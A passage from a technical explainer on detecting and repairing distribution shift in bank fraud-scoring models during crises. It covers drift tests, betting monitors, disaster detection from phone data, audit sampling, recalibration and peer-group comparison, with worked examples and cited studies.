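With *n* cases in each sample and no real change, *D* exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) only 5% of the time. This limit is 0.14 for 200 cases and 0.002 for a million. A large bank would therefore find a "significant" difference between almost any Friday and Saturday. It is again more useful to compare *D* with the gaps between similar days in the past.

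Testing many features adds false alarms. If a bank tests 14 independent features every day at the 5% level, it will get at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test stricter but less likely to detect a small change. Singh recommends the correction when stability matters most, but the study's detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it, so they are weak evidence of how much it helps in practice.

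### All features together

Monitors that track each feature separately can't detect a change in how features combine. Suppose 5% of ordinary accounts have a new device, 5% are used from an unfamiliar town, and 0.25% show both. If a shock raises the overlap to 2% but leaves each feature at 5%, none of these monitors will react. Yet eight times as many honest customers now show both features, a combination the fraud model treats as strong evidence of theft.

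A classifier that learns to tell old data from new can detect this. The bank labels last month's accounts "old" and today's "new", trains a model on half of them and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the model can only guess, and its AUC will be close to 0.5. Singh used logistic regression, which in its basic form responds only to changes in the features' averages and would miss the overlap, but a model with decision trees could find it.

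Singh's alarm level for this method is an AUC of 0.6. If a share *q* of today's accounts look unmistakably different from before and the rest look the same, the AUC is 0.5 + *q*/2. A shock would therefore have to completely change the behaviour of 20% of customers to trigger the alarm.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is still the standard comparison of such methods. They altered small images of digits and objects in various ways and recorded how often each test detected the change. The best method ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, with the Bonferroni correction, on the outputs of the image classifier already in use. With 500 new images, this detected 65% of the changes, compared with 42% for a classifier trained to tell old images from new. This suits banks, because they already have the scores. But images are very different from payments, and *Failing Loudly* leaves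 data with correlations over time as an open problem.

Their results also show that a partial shock is easy to miss. With 500 images, the best approach detected 82% of changes that affected every image but only 44% of changes that affected a tenth of the images.

The old-versus-new classifier can also list the cases to which it gives the highest probability of being new. An analyst who reads fifty of them may quickly see that they are all petrol purchases along the same motorway. This helps to explain a change in the data, though such a change doesn't always make the fraud scores worse.

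### Monitors that never stop

A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year. Several monitors from 2025 and 2026 avoid this by treating detection as a betting game. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, start with a stake of 1 and bet on whether each new score will rank high or low among a fixed set of reference scores. If *p* is the rank, from 0 to 1, each bet multiplies the stake by

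1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε)

where η is the size and direction of the bet, ε allows for error in the reference data, and κ is a scaling constant. While nothing has changed, no bet makes money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 to 5%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the reference data are representative.

The reference data have to stay fixed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that when a monitor keeps adding new data to its reference set, data from after the change make later data look normal. A population baseline that the bank refreshes every hour has the same problem.

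These methods used to detect changes slowly after long quiet periods, because the gambler gradually lost money and had to win it back. Liu and colleagues address this by keeping part of the stake in reserve for every possible starting time. In their experiments, after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations, their monitor detected changes two to five times faster than earlier monitors.

The betting monitor's guarantee assumes that scores are independent and follow one distribution. An ordinary weekend violates that assumption, so a bank would first have to correct for the calendar. The monitor also needs at least five observations for the stake to reach 20, because each bet can at most double it. With one observation a day, a simple margin of four standard deviations will detect a sudden shock on the first day, while the betting monitor will detect it on the fifth at best. Betting suits slow drift,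 or data that arrive every minute.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a detector that controls the average time until a false alarm, rather than the chance of ever having one. The detector learns what kind of change to bet on as data arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that tracks the model's errors directly, which requires a small number of true labels.

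### Finding disasters in phone records

Some researchers look for times when many people break from their habits at once, because these may reveal a disaster before official reports arrive. Their results show how well a synchrony monitor works and how often harmless events trigger it.

Dobra, Williams and Eagle (2014), in *Spatiotemporal Detection of Unusual Human Population Behavior Using Mobile Phone Data*, used three and a half years of records from one Rwandan phone company. They divided the country into squares 5 km wide, 155 of which had a phone mast at some point. For each square, they compared how much callers phoned and moved on a given day with other days in 60-day windows, and marked days that were unusually high or low. They joined neighbouring squares with the same anomaly into clusters, assuming that each cluster probably had a single cause.

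The system had some clear successes. It detected unusually high calls and movement in ten squares on 3 February 2008, when earthquakes struck near Lake Kivu. The ten included all nine Rwandan squares that had masts within 50 km of the epicentres. The system also flagged a cluster of four squares near the Congolese border the day after armed attacks there, and detected unusually low activity in 45 squares during mass protests in November 2008.

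But it reacted even more strongly to holidays. On Christmas Eve 2008, calls and movement were unusually high in 59 squares, almost six times as many as on the day of the earthquakes. On 24 April 2008, activity was unusually low in 61 squares, and Dobra and colleagues found no event to explain it. A fault in the phone network may have been the cause. The researchers inferred movement from calls, so lost calls would have reduced both.

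Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from this study. The researchers looked for a matching event after finding each anomaly, and accepted events from the day before, so some matches may be coincidences. They linked one nationwide increase to the signing of a treaty, but admit that it is unclear why a treaty would make people travel more. Some emergencies produced no anomaly that the system could detect. Protests, floods and violence mostly coincided with less calling and movement, not more, which directly affects how to set limits.

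Lu, Wrathall and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting climate adaptation with mobile network data in Bangladesh*, tested a simpler rule on 5.1 million phone users around Cyclone Mahasen, which struck on 16 May 2013. They flagged an area when its activity was more than three standard deviations from its average. If activity follows a normal curve, chance alone would flag about three areas in a thousand each day, so they also counted how many flags occurred together.

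The largest and longest cluster of unusual calling coincided with the cyclone. As it came ashore before dawn, calls in the coastal district of Barguna rose to 15 times their usual level. The same rule flagged the Bengali New Year, violent protests, a rainstorm and a religious festival. The New Year produced more flags for unusual movement between places than the cyclone did.

Phone top-ups were more specific. People bought extra credit on the day before the storm, and these anomalies occurred almost only around the area where it would strike. A feature that reflects preparation for danger may separate disasters from holidays better than a measure of general activity. However, this evidence comes from one storm, and both studies used averages that included data from days after the event, which would not be available to a live monitor.

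### Evidence about an event or about a person

The third example scores individuals. Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Evacuation Decisions Using Representations of Individuals' Pre-Disaster Web Search Behavior*, wanted to know who had fled the floods in western Japan in July 2018. From phone locations in June, they estimated where each person usually was at each hour of each day of the week. A person's anomaly score was

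θ = (p<sub>before</sub> − p<sub>during</sub>) / s<sub>before</sub>

where *p* measures how typical the person's locations were just before or during the disaster, and *s* is the standard deviation of that measure beforehand. A survey had found that 4.6% of affected people evacuated, so the researchers counted people with scores above 4 as evacuees, which gave a similar percentage.

Matching the total doesn't show that they picked the right people. A man who drove across the city to rescue his mother could also score above 4. The paper's 84% accuracy measures how well these labels could be predicted from people's earlier web searches, not how often the labels were correct.

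Yabe and colleagues treat the score as evidence of a flood's effect on someone, but a bank's fraud team could calculate the same score and count it against that person as a sign of a stolen phone. *Urban Anomaly Analytics* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of systems that monitor cities, similarly separates unexpected crowds from anomalous individuals. It describes how analysts use data to infer how crowds moved, and then infer what event caused the movement.

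Whether an account's unusual activity suggests fraud or a change across the population depends on how many other accounts are doing the same thing. If an evacuation raises the number of accounts over their personal limits from 10,000 to 50,000 and the amount of fraud stays the same, each of these accounts is only a fifth as likely to be fraudulent as before, since about four in five are over their limits only because of the evacuation. The increase is very strong evidence that something has happened, even though being over the limit is now weak evidence of fraud in any one account.

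The bank can give the model, or the person reviewing the case, the share of similar accounts that are outside their usual range. Ilse's purchase of a train ticket at two in the morning looks less suspicious when 40% of customers in Ghent are also doing something unusual that night.

### Local shocks in national averages

That note is possible only if the bank calculates the share for Ghent. Suppose a burst dam empties a town with 2,000 of the bank's million accounts, and the share of them over their limits rises from 1% to 20%, or from about 20 accounts to 400. The national share rises only from 1% to 1.038%, and that increase is less than one standard deviation of the share on ordinary Tuesdays.

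Cyclone Mahasen had a similarly local effect. Calls rose 15-fold in Barguna but stayed close to normal in Chittagong, where forecasters had expected the storm to land. Among the 24 US hospitals, the share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger ones, but the change varied at the smaller ones.

Monitoring more regions produces more false alarms. If a bank monitors 500 regions and flags any that are three standard deviations above normal, chance will produce about two false alarms every three days. The clustering rule from Rwanda reduces this number. If each region has about six neighbours and the bank raises an alarm only when it flags two adjacent regions together, chance alone would produce a false alarm about once a year. The real rate would be higher because neighbouring regions share weather and local holidays.

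Customers can be divided by more than geography. A war abroad may affect mainly customers with family there, and a factory closure may affect one employer's staff in several towns. The old-versus-new classifier can help find such groups, because the cases it classifies with the most confidence may share a trait that nobody had thought to monitor.

### Attacks and faults that look like a shock

A criminal with a list of stolen passwords can log in to 5,000 accounts in one night, all from devices the bank has never seen. In a bank with a million accounts, this raises the share of accounts outside their usual range by 0.5 percentage points, the same rise from 1% to 1.5% that was unmistakable in the synchrony example. The bank can infer from the rise that many accounts changed together, but if it treats an attack as a shock, it will relax its checks while thieves are emptying accounts.

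A fault in the bank's own data can look like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that the same change in the data can come from the population or from the software that calculates the features. For instance, an app update that resets device numbers would make every customer who installs it appear to have a new device.

Research on computer networks suggests one way to recognise an attack. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) represented network traffic as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. An attacker scanning a network has to contact many machines, which leaves a pattern unlike the varied connections of legitimate users. The researchers also scored each feature for how much it drifted over time and chose the more stable ones. In the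 last test period, these features scored 0.60 on their measure of how much detection performance survives, compared with 0.38 for basic traffic data.

Michel and colleagues argue that attackers can't freely change behaviour that the attack depends on. In banking, this would mean looking at where the money goes. Thieves have to collect it, so many victims may pay the same few accounts, while evacuees pay thousands of different hotels, shops and relatives. They did not test bank accounts, so the signs in this table are judgements for a fraud team to check.

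| Sign | Population-wide shock | Coordinated attack | Data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | People in one place or situation | Accounts with a shared weakness, such as a leaked password | Users of one app version or data supplier |
| New recipients | Many and varied | Often a few accounts | No change |
| Timing | Builds over hours, mostly while people are awake | Can start within minutes, at any hour | Starts with a software release |
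| Other features | Several change in ways that fit the event | Mostly those the attacker controls | Often only one changes |
| Outside evidence | Weather warnings, news, phone traffic | Usually none at first | An entry in the software log |

None of these signs is conclusive. After an earthquake, thousands of people may donate to the same relief fund, which looks like money flowing to a thief's collection account. Evacuees in a shelter may share Wi-Fi, so the bank sees them all at one internet address. In a bank run, customers may all move money to the same two or three large banks, so their bank has to check whether the transfers go to the same account or to each customer's own account.

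A shock and an attack can also happen together. Suppose an evacuation affects a region with 100,000 of the bank's million accounts, and 50,000 of them leave their usual range. That night, thieves break into 5,000 accounts spread evenly across the country. Nationally, the attack adds little to the rise caused by the evacuation. If the bank leaves out the evacuated region, the other 900,000 accounts should be behaving normally, and the 4,500 victims among them raise the share outside their usual range from 1% to 1.5%. This check would miss an attack confined to the evacuated region.

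## Testing whether the scores still separate the groups

When a monitor detects that customers are behaving differently, the bank still has to find out whether its fraud scores rank thieves above honest people. Feature drift is poor evidence on that question, and the bank can get a much better answer by investigating a few hundred well-chosen accounts.

### Drift without damage, and damage without drift

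In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi trained fraud models on the earliest 60% of a public payments dataset and split the rest into four consecutive windows. In each window, 54% to 70% of the 376 features differed significantly from the training period. Yet the AUC of a supervised model did not fall significantly in any window, and the largest measured fall was 0.004.

Many of those features had probably changed very little. With 354,324 payments in the training period and 59,054 in each window, a gap of only about 0.006 between the cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Ozechi also tested whether the link between the features and fraud had changed, by checking whether fraud labels helped a classifier tell old payments from new ones, and found no sign of change. But only 3–4% of the payments were fraudulent, so the labels could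 hardly have improved the classifier's accuracy even if fraud had changed a great deal.

An isolation forest did much worse on the same payments. This anomaly detector gives a high score to any payment that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. Its average precision fell by 46% between the first and last windows. Fraud was 13% rarer in the last window, which accounts for only part of the fall. Because models can perform so differently on the same payments, a count of drifted features can't show whether a particular model has failed. The payments came from ordinary months, and a crisis would probably change the features more.

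Scores can also fail while the features stay the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial changes to the same dataset. Monitors that needed no labels detected every change that affected the features, but missed the changes that affected only the link between the features and fraud. No monitor of features alone could have detected those changes, because the distribution of the features stayed the same. Thieves can cause this kind of failure by learning to pay the way ordinary customers do.

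Steady totals are not reassuring either. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a fraud model that, after retraining, starts to treat membership of one customer group as a sign of fraud. The group makes 30% of payments, and membership has no connection with fraud. The simulated bank adjusts its threshold so that it still declines 12.5% of payments, and its fraud losses barely change. But the share of honest payments it declines rises from 11% to 25% in that group and falls to 5% among everyone else.

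Neither the decline rate nor the fraud losses triggered an alarm in the 200 batches of 1,000 payments after the change. Aldridge and Krawciw's monitor raised an alarm after 13 batches. It measures how far wrong decisions lie from the threshold, so it reacts when a model starts making high-confidence errors. Because it needs true labels, it would run weeks late in a real bank. Splitting the decline rate by customer group would have revealed the change immediately and without labels, but only if the bank had checked the affected group.

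### Where to draw the audit sample

The worked example has a million accounts, 1,000 of them fraudulent. In case A the crisis raises everyone's scores by 2, and in case B it raises only honest customers' scores by 2. To find out which case it faces, the bank raises its threshold from 2.5 to 4.5 and investigates a random 400 of the remaining alerts. It should find about 40 frauds in case A and about 4 in case B.

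Random variation is very unlikely to mask a difference that large. The standard deviation is about 6 frauds in case A and 2 in case B, so a bank that diagnoses case A when it finds 15 or more frauds would be wrong less than once in 10,000 samples. Even a sample of 100 alerts, with about 10 frauds in case A and 1 in case B, would usually be enough to tell the cases apart.

Sampling alerts from above the old threshold of 2.5 is a poor way to tell the two cases apart, because in both cases about 302,000 honest customers score between 2.5 and 4.5 and far outnumber the thieves. The bank would have to investigate about 30,000 alerts to distinguish the cases with a 5% risk of error.

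| Expected frauds in a random sample | Case A | Case B | Case B with ten times the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 alerts above 4.5 | 40 | 4 | 39 |
| 400 alerts above 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 accounts below 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.4 |

If fraud has also become ten times as common, the bank finds about 39 frauds among its 400 alerts and wrongly concludes that it is in case A. To avoid this mistake, the bank can check a second sample of 1,000 accounts below the threshold. This sample would most likely contain no frauds in case A, but about nine if the scores had failed and fraud had become ten times as common.

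The bank can also make the opposite mistake and blame the scores when the target group has merely become rarer. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied a score that US veterans' hospitals use to predict which patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. Its precision fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, but the share of patients with either outcome also fell, from 3.8% to 3.0%. If a flag had kept its 2016 likelihood ratio of about 5.7, precision would still have dropped to about 14.9%, so most of the decline came from the base rate. That may be why retraining the model without the features most associated with drift did not help. The researchers always flagged the top tenth of scores, so counting flags could not have detected any of these changes.

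Finding about 20 frauds in 400 alerts may mean that the crisis has reached only some customers. In case C, where scores rise in just one region, a single threshold of about 3.87 restores the normal number of false alerts. About 388 of the 400 sampled alerts would then come from that region, and 11 of those would be frauds, compared with 9 of the other 12. Staff should therefore record each customer's location and anything else that might define the affected group, along with the verdict.

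The sample has to be random. Reviewers usually start with the highest scores, where fraud is most common, so the cases they have already finished would exaggerate precision. Reviewers also need evidence that was not used to calculate the score, or the audit will repeat the classifier's mistakes.

### Fraud below the threshold

An audit of alerts measures precision, not how much fraud the bank misses. With the threshold at 4.5, the bank misses about 309 frauds in case A (one in 3,200 accounts) and 933 in case B (one in 1,070), among roughly 993,000 unflagged accounts. To distinguish the two cases using only unflagged accounts, with a 5% risk of error, the bank would have to investigate about 16,000 of them.

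Measuring the missed fraud takes far more work. If a sample contains *k* frauds, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*k* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 frauds. In case B, the bank would have to investigate about 102,000 accounts to find that many.

The bank can try to save effort by dividing the unflagged accounts into bands by score and sampling some bands more heavily. The estimate is then

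missed fraud = Σ N<sub>h</sub> × f<sub>h</sub> / n<sub>h</sub>

where N<sub>h</sub> is the number of accounts in band *h*, n<sub>h</sub> is the number that staff investigate and f<sub>h</sub> is the number of frauds they find. In case B, the best division of effort among three bands, with boundaries at 2.5 and 3.5, saves only about 15%, because the scores no longer give much indication of who the thieves are. Sampling only the accounts just below the threshold would not distinguish the cases at all. By coincidence, about 242 frauds have scores between 3.5 and 4.5 in both.

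### Labels that are late, missing or wrong

The labels a bank gets without investigating come mostly from customers' complaints. Solozobov calls the wait for these labels a blind period, and notes that confirming a possible problem can take six months or more after it is detected. Payment firms commonly wait 120 days or longer before they judge a fraud model.

Incomplete labels can make a working classifier seem to have failed. If a fifth of fraud reports normally arrive within a week, then one week after drawing the sample in case A, the bank would know of only 8 of the 40 frauds, and precision would appear to be 2%. The bank can avoid this error by comparing alerts of the same age. A sample of 400 alerts from a normal month would also have shown about 8 frauds after a week, whereas case B would show about 1. Even this comparison can mislead in an evacuation, because people in a shelter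 may take longer to check their statements.

Blocked payments produce no complaints, so a bank that blocks everything above 4.5 learns nothing about the precision of its alerts. Counting every blocked payment as a prevented fraud would put precision at 100%, however inaccurate the scores were. The bank can measure precision by letting a random sample of flagged payments through as a control group, like the one at Booking.com. At a hypothetical average loss of €300, letting 400 payments through would cost about €12,000 in case A and €1,200 in case B, so the test costs less when the scores have failed.

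Holding the sampled payments and asking the customers whether they made them is usually quicker. Many will answer within minutes, but those who don't can undermine the result. Suppose that in case B 300 of 400 customers reply and 3 report a fraud. If the other 100 remain unknown, the number of frauds could be anywhere from 3 to 103, which includes the 40 of case A. If staff keep trying until only 20 are unknown, the range narrows to roughly 4 to 24, which makes case A very unlikely.

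Silence is hard to interpret in a crisis because the customer may have no power, or a thief may have taken over the phone. The bank should use contact details that predate the suspicious activity, since otherwise the thief may confirm the payment. If a fraudster has persuaded the customer to move money, the customer will also confirm the payment, so for large transfers staff need to ask why the customer is paying and who suggested it.

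### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because labels are slow and expensive, researchers have looked for ways to estimate performance from unlabelled data. The simplest is to use the model's probabilities. If 100 alerts have an average fraud probability of 60%, the estimate is 60 frauds. This works only while the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Solozobov notes that such estimates are typically too optimistic when the link between features and fraud changes. In the worked example, the pre-crisis probabilities imply that about 95% of alerts above 4.5 are frauds in case A and 94% in case B, but the true figures are 10% and 1%.

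*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate a model's error rate on new, unlabelled cases from its confidence. If a model was wrong on 10% of old labelled cases, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below. If 25% of new cases fall below the same level, it estimates an error rate of 25%. On images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Accuracy is a poor measure for fraud, though, because a model that flags nobody is 99.9% accurate when one account in 1,000 is fraudulent.

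Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method works for every kind of shift. Working out a model's accuracy from old labelled data and new unlabelled data requires a further assumption that determines how likely each new case is to belong to the target group. Suppose the bank's alerts double from about 6,900 to 13,800 with the threshold at 2.5.

| Assumption | Frauds among the alerts | Precision |
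|---|---|---|
| An alert is as likely to be a fraud as before | 1,380 | 10% |
| Each group behaves as before, but fraud is more common | 7,660 | 55% |
| Only honest customers have changed their behaviour | 691 | 5% |

Researchers call the first assumption covariate shift and the second label shift. A method that relies on one gives the wrong answer when the other is true. The alerts are consistent with both, so they can't be used to tell which is true. In a crisis, the third assumption is often closer to the truth than either of these.

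Newer methods still need assumptions, though different ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that corrects a model's overconfidence separately for each class. This matters for fraud because a single correction would mostly reflect the honest majority. MOVAL can estimate the AUC as well as accuracy, but Garg and colleagues' proof applies to it too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* covers another approach, in which shifts are simulated in advance and a second model is trained to predict performance under them. A bank would have to simulate something like the evacuation before it happened.

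*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that generates many plausible variants of a model and records how much the most divergent one disagrees with the original on familiar data. It raises an alarm if the disagreement on new data is unusually large. On hospital records, D3M gave few false alarms when the data drifted over several years without harming the model. It raised alarms when the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included many older patients.

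D3M's results on small samples were erratic. With 50 cases from a heart disease dataset, it detected 69% of failures on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points. It might also miss a failure like case B, because if every variant has learned from the same old data that a new device in an unfamiliar town means theft, they will all agree that the evacuees are thieves.

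*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines many predictions with a few true labels. The basic calculation is

corrected rate = average prediction for all cases + average of (true status − prediction) in the labelled sample

In case B, the predictions for alerts above 4.5 average 94%, but only about 1% of the alerts in the audit sample are frauds. The correction is about −93 percentage points, and the final estimate is about 1%. The predictions are so inaccurate here that they add almost nothing to the audit. Roughly accurate predictions would let the bank reach the same precision with a smaller sample.

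### A failure with fewer alerts

The pandemic led to many more sepsis alerts in US hospitals, but a model at a cancer centre in Pennsylvania produced too few alerts. The model estimates the risk that an outpatient will die within 180 days. When the risk is at least 10%, it prompts doctors to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's performance in the 14 months before the pandemic with its performance from June to December 2020.

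| | Before the pandemic | June–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a high-risk flag | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Deaths the model missed | 41.0% | 57.5% |
| Visits by phone or video | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Visits with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |

When the researchers counted each patient's first visit in each period, the detection rate fell from 59% to about 42%, a relative fall of 28%. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022), an article by members of the research team, rounds this to 30%. When they counted a randomly chosen visit instead, detection fell less, from 71.5% to 59.8%, a relative fall of 16%.

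Missing laboratory tests were part of the cause. In late 2020, the average predicted risk was 14.0% for visits with recent tests and 1.5% for those without. New America explains that a model built before the pandemic may have treated people who rarely saw a doctor as healthy. During the pandemic, sick people also stayed away, so they left less data and the model gave them lower scores. Overall mortality was similar in the two periods, so the fall in flags did not mean patients had become healthier.

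But the increase in visits without tests can't explain the whole fall in average predicted risk. If visits with and without tests had kept those average scores throughout, the increase would have lowered the average by only 0.8 percentage points, whereas Parikh and colleagues measured a fall of 2.2 points. Patients may also have had fewer tests each, or differed in ways that the records did not capture.

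The published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that calibration and the model's overall ability to rank patients did not decline markedly. The failure may therefore have been more a downward shift in scores than a loss of separation, in which case a lower threshold would have recovered many of the missed patients. Patients without recent tests probably needed a different threshold from everyone else, as the affected region does in case C.

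A stable AUC, which measures overall ranking, is less reassuring when the outcome is rare. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examines models that predict death after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. For one type of model, the pandemic hardly changed the AUC but sharply worsened the trade-off between precision and detection rate.

The cancer centre's model prompted fewer conversations, so doctors had no excess alerts to complain about. A random audit of unflagged patients could have found the missed cases, but complete labels would have taken 180 days. In the meantime, the hospital could have counted each week how many visits were by patients without recent tests.

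## Adjusting thresholds, comparing with peers and retraining

Once an audit has shown how the scores failed, the bank can choose a repair. Raising the threshold is enough when every score has risen by the same amount. If the crisis reaches only some customers, the bank can compare each account with similar accounts. If thieves and honest customers now score alike, the bank needs different features or a new model.

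### Moving the threshold

The quickest way to choose a new threshold is to raise the current one until the number of alerts returns to normal. This fully repairs case A, but in case B it hides that the bank now catches only 67 frauds.

A cost-based threshold makes the loss visible. Suppose reviewing an alert costs €6 and stopping a fraud saves €300. A review then pays for itself if the account has at least a 2% chance of being fraudulent. In normal times, a score of about 2.5, the bank's existing threshold, corresponds to a 2% chance.

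To apply this rule in a crisis, the bank has to recalibrate, which means working out what probability of fraud each score now stands for. Platt scaling, one of the methods that Tax and colleagues list, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, using recent cases whose true status the bank knows:

ln(odds of fraud) = a + b × score

| | a | b | Score with a 2% chance of fraud | Alerts above it | Frauds caught |
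|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | −11.4 | 3 | 2.5 | 6,900 | 691 |
| Case A | −17.4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6,900 | 691 |
| Case B | −9.4 | 1 | 5.5 | 230 | 6 |

In case A only the constant *a* changes. In case B the slope *b* also falls from 3 to 1, so each extra point of score multiplies the odds of fraud by about 3 instead of 20. The cost rule then cuts the queue to 230 alerts, which is clearly too few for a working system. If the bank kept the threshold at 4.5 instead, it would spend about €38,000 on reviews to save €20,000.

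Recalibration needs recent labels, which the audit sample can provide. In case A, finding 40 frauds among 400 alerts determines *a* to within about 0.3, equivalent to 0.1 points of score, if *b* has not changed. Estimating *b* as well requires audited cases from a wide range of scores.

A false alert can also do more harm in a crisis. A declined payment, normally a nuisance, can leave an evacuee without petrol. Tax and colleagues note that some harms, such as damage to a firm's reputation, are hard to express in money. If the bank values the harm of each false alert at €20, a review is worthwhile only when the probability of fraud is above about 8%. In case A, that means a threshold of 5.0, at which the bank catches half the frauds with about 1,350 false alerts.

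### Comparing customers with their peers

A single threshold works badly in case C, where the crisis reaches a fifth of accounts. Peer-group analysis can adjust for a partial shock by judging each account against others that used to behave like it. The statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand proposed the method in 2001. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, applied it to real card payments in these steps:

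1. They summarised each account's activity with three numbers: the average payment, the number of payments, and how widely the payments were spread over 16 groups of merchants and cash machines.
2. They divided three months of history into eight segments and calculated the three numbers for each, which gave 24 numbers per account. After rescaling them so that the segments were comparable, they looked for the accounts with the most similar numbers.
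3. Every midnight in the fourth month, they calculated the three numbers again for the past seven days, for the account and for its 100 closest peers that had been active in that time.
4. They measured how far the account was from its peers and flagged it if the distance exceeded a threshold.

The distance in the last step is

distance = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

where *y* holds the account's three numbers, μ holds the peers' averages, and *C* describes how much the peers vary and how their numbers move together. With only one number per account, this is the number of standard deviations between the account and the peer average.

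Ilse usually spends about €500 a week. Suppose her peers do too, with a standard deviation of €100. In the week of the evacuation she spends €1,000, which is 5 standard deviations above the usual average. But her peers average €900 that week, with a standard deviation of €200, so she is only 0.5 standard deviations above them.

The comparison also makes theft harder to detect. If a thief bought a €420 laptop with her card in a normal week, her total would be 4.2 standard deviations above her peers' average. In the evacuation week, the same purchase would bring her total to €1,420, or 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Comparing her with peers corrects for the general rise in spending, but not for the extra variation between people who are all improvising.

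The evidence that the method works on cards is encouraging but limited. Weston and colleagues tested it on about 4,000 accounts that had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months. About 6% of these accounts had fraud in the fourth month. As a check, they also compared each account with all the others, which is an ordinary search for outliers. They concluded that peer groups could find frauds that did not stand out from the population as a whole. However, the 6% fraud rate is far above a normal bank's, the accounts were unusually busy, and the test was not designed around a population-wide shock.

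Weston and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit every account, because some customers have no close peers. They measure the quality of a peer group by the average squared difference between the account and its peers over time. During a crisis, a bank could recalculate this measure daily. If it rises sharply across many groups, customers who used to behave alike have reacted differently, and the comparison is no longer reliable.

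### Peer comparison in cases A, B and C

The bank can apply the same idea directly to its fraud scores by subtracting the peers' average from each account's score. This table assumes large peer groups of almost entirely honest customers and an unchanged threshold of 2.5.

| Situation | Peers | False alerts | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all scores up by 2 | Any | 6,200 | 691 |
| B: ordinary scores up by 2 | Any | 6,200 | 67 |
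| C: a fifth of all scores up by 2 | From the same region | 6,200 | 691 |
| C: a fifth of all scores up by 2 | From the whole country | 38,300 | 628 |

Peer comparison does not improve the separation in case B. Subtracting 2 from every account returns honest customers to 0 but also moves thieves from 3 to 1, so the gap remains 1. Raising the threshold to 4.5 gives the same result.

In case C, the result of peer comparison depends on whether the peers share the customer's exposure to the crisis. If they come from the whole country, only a fifth of them are in the affected region, so their average score rises by 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 leaves evacuees' scores 1.6 too high, and evacuees receive about 96% of the false alerts.

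Peers chosen only for their past spending may live anywhere. Weston and colleagues mention systems that instead group people by known traits, such as employees with the same job or health-care providers in the same area and speciality. A bank could combine both approaches by looking for similar spenders within one district. Even so, two neighbours with identical shopping habits may react differently to a flood if only one has a car.

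Larger peer groups give a steadier average, but their members are less alike. Random variation in the average would raise false alerts in case A from 6,200 to about 6,400 with 100 peers, or to about 8,600 with 10.

Fraud among the peers can also make thefts harder to detect. Suppose a leak at one employer exposes 40 of the 100 accounts in a group, and thieves use them all in the same week. The group's average score rises by 1.2, and the bank catches about 24% of the thefts instead of 69%. Weston and colleagues' remedy is to keep only the 75% of peers that have strayed least from their own peer groups. This could backfire in a partial evacuation. If a fifth of a group has fled, the rule would remove mostly evacuees from the comparison, and evacuees would be judged against people who stayed at home.

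Peer comparison can help more in case B if the bank applies it to the features themselves. A feature that records only "unfamiliar town" has the same value for every unfamiliar town. If 40 of Ilse's 100 peers have fled to Ostend and none to Lille, a payment in Ostend is ordinary, but one in Lille is still worth checking. The bank could recover some separation this way, but we can't tell how much from the one-number scores in the worked example.

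### Removing features that have failed

A bank can undo much of the damage in case B if it knows which features caused the failure. Two new habits, each with an old likelihood ratio of 20, were enough to raise honest customers' scores by about 2. Suppose these habits are using a new device and being in an unfamiliar town, and the bank then stops counting both. Honest customers' scores fall back to about 0. Only 10% of fraudulent accounts show each feature, so the average fraudulent score falls by 0.2, to 2.8. With roughly the normal number of false alerts, the bank would then catch about 620 frauds, compared with 67 after raising the threshold.

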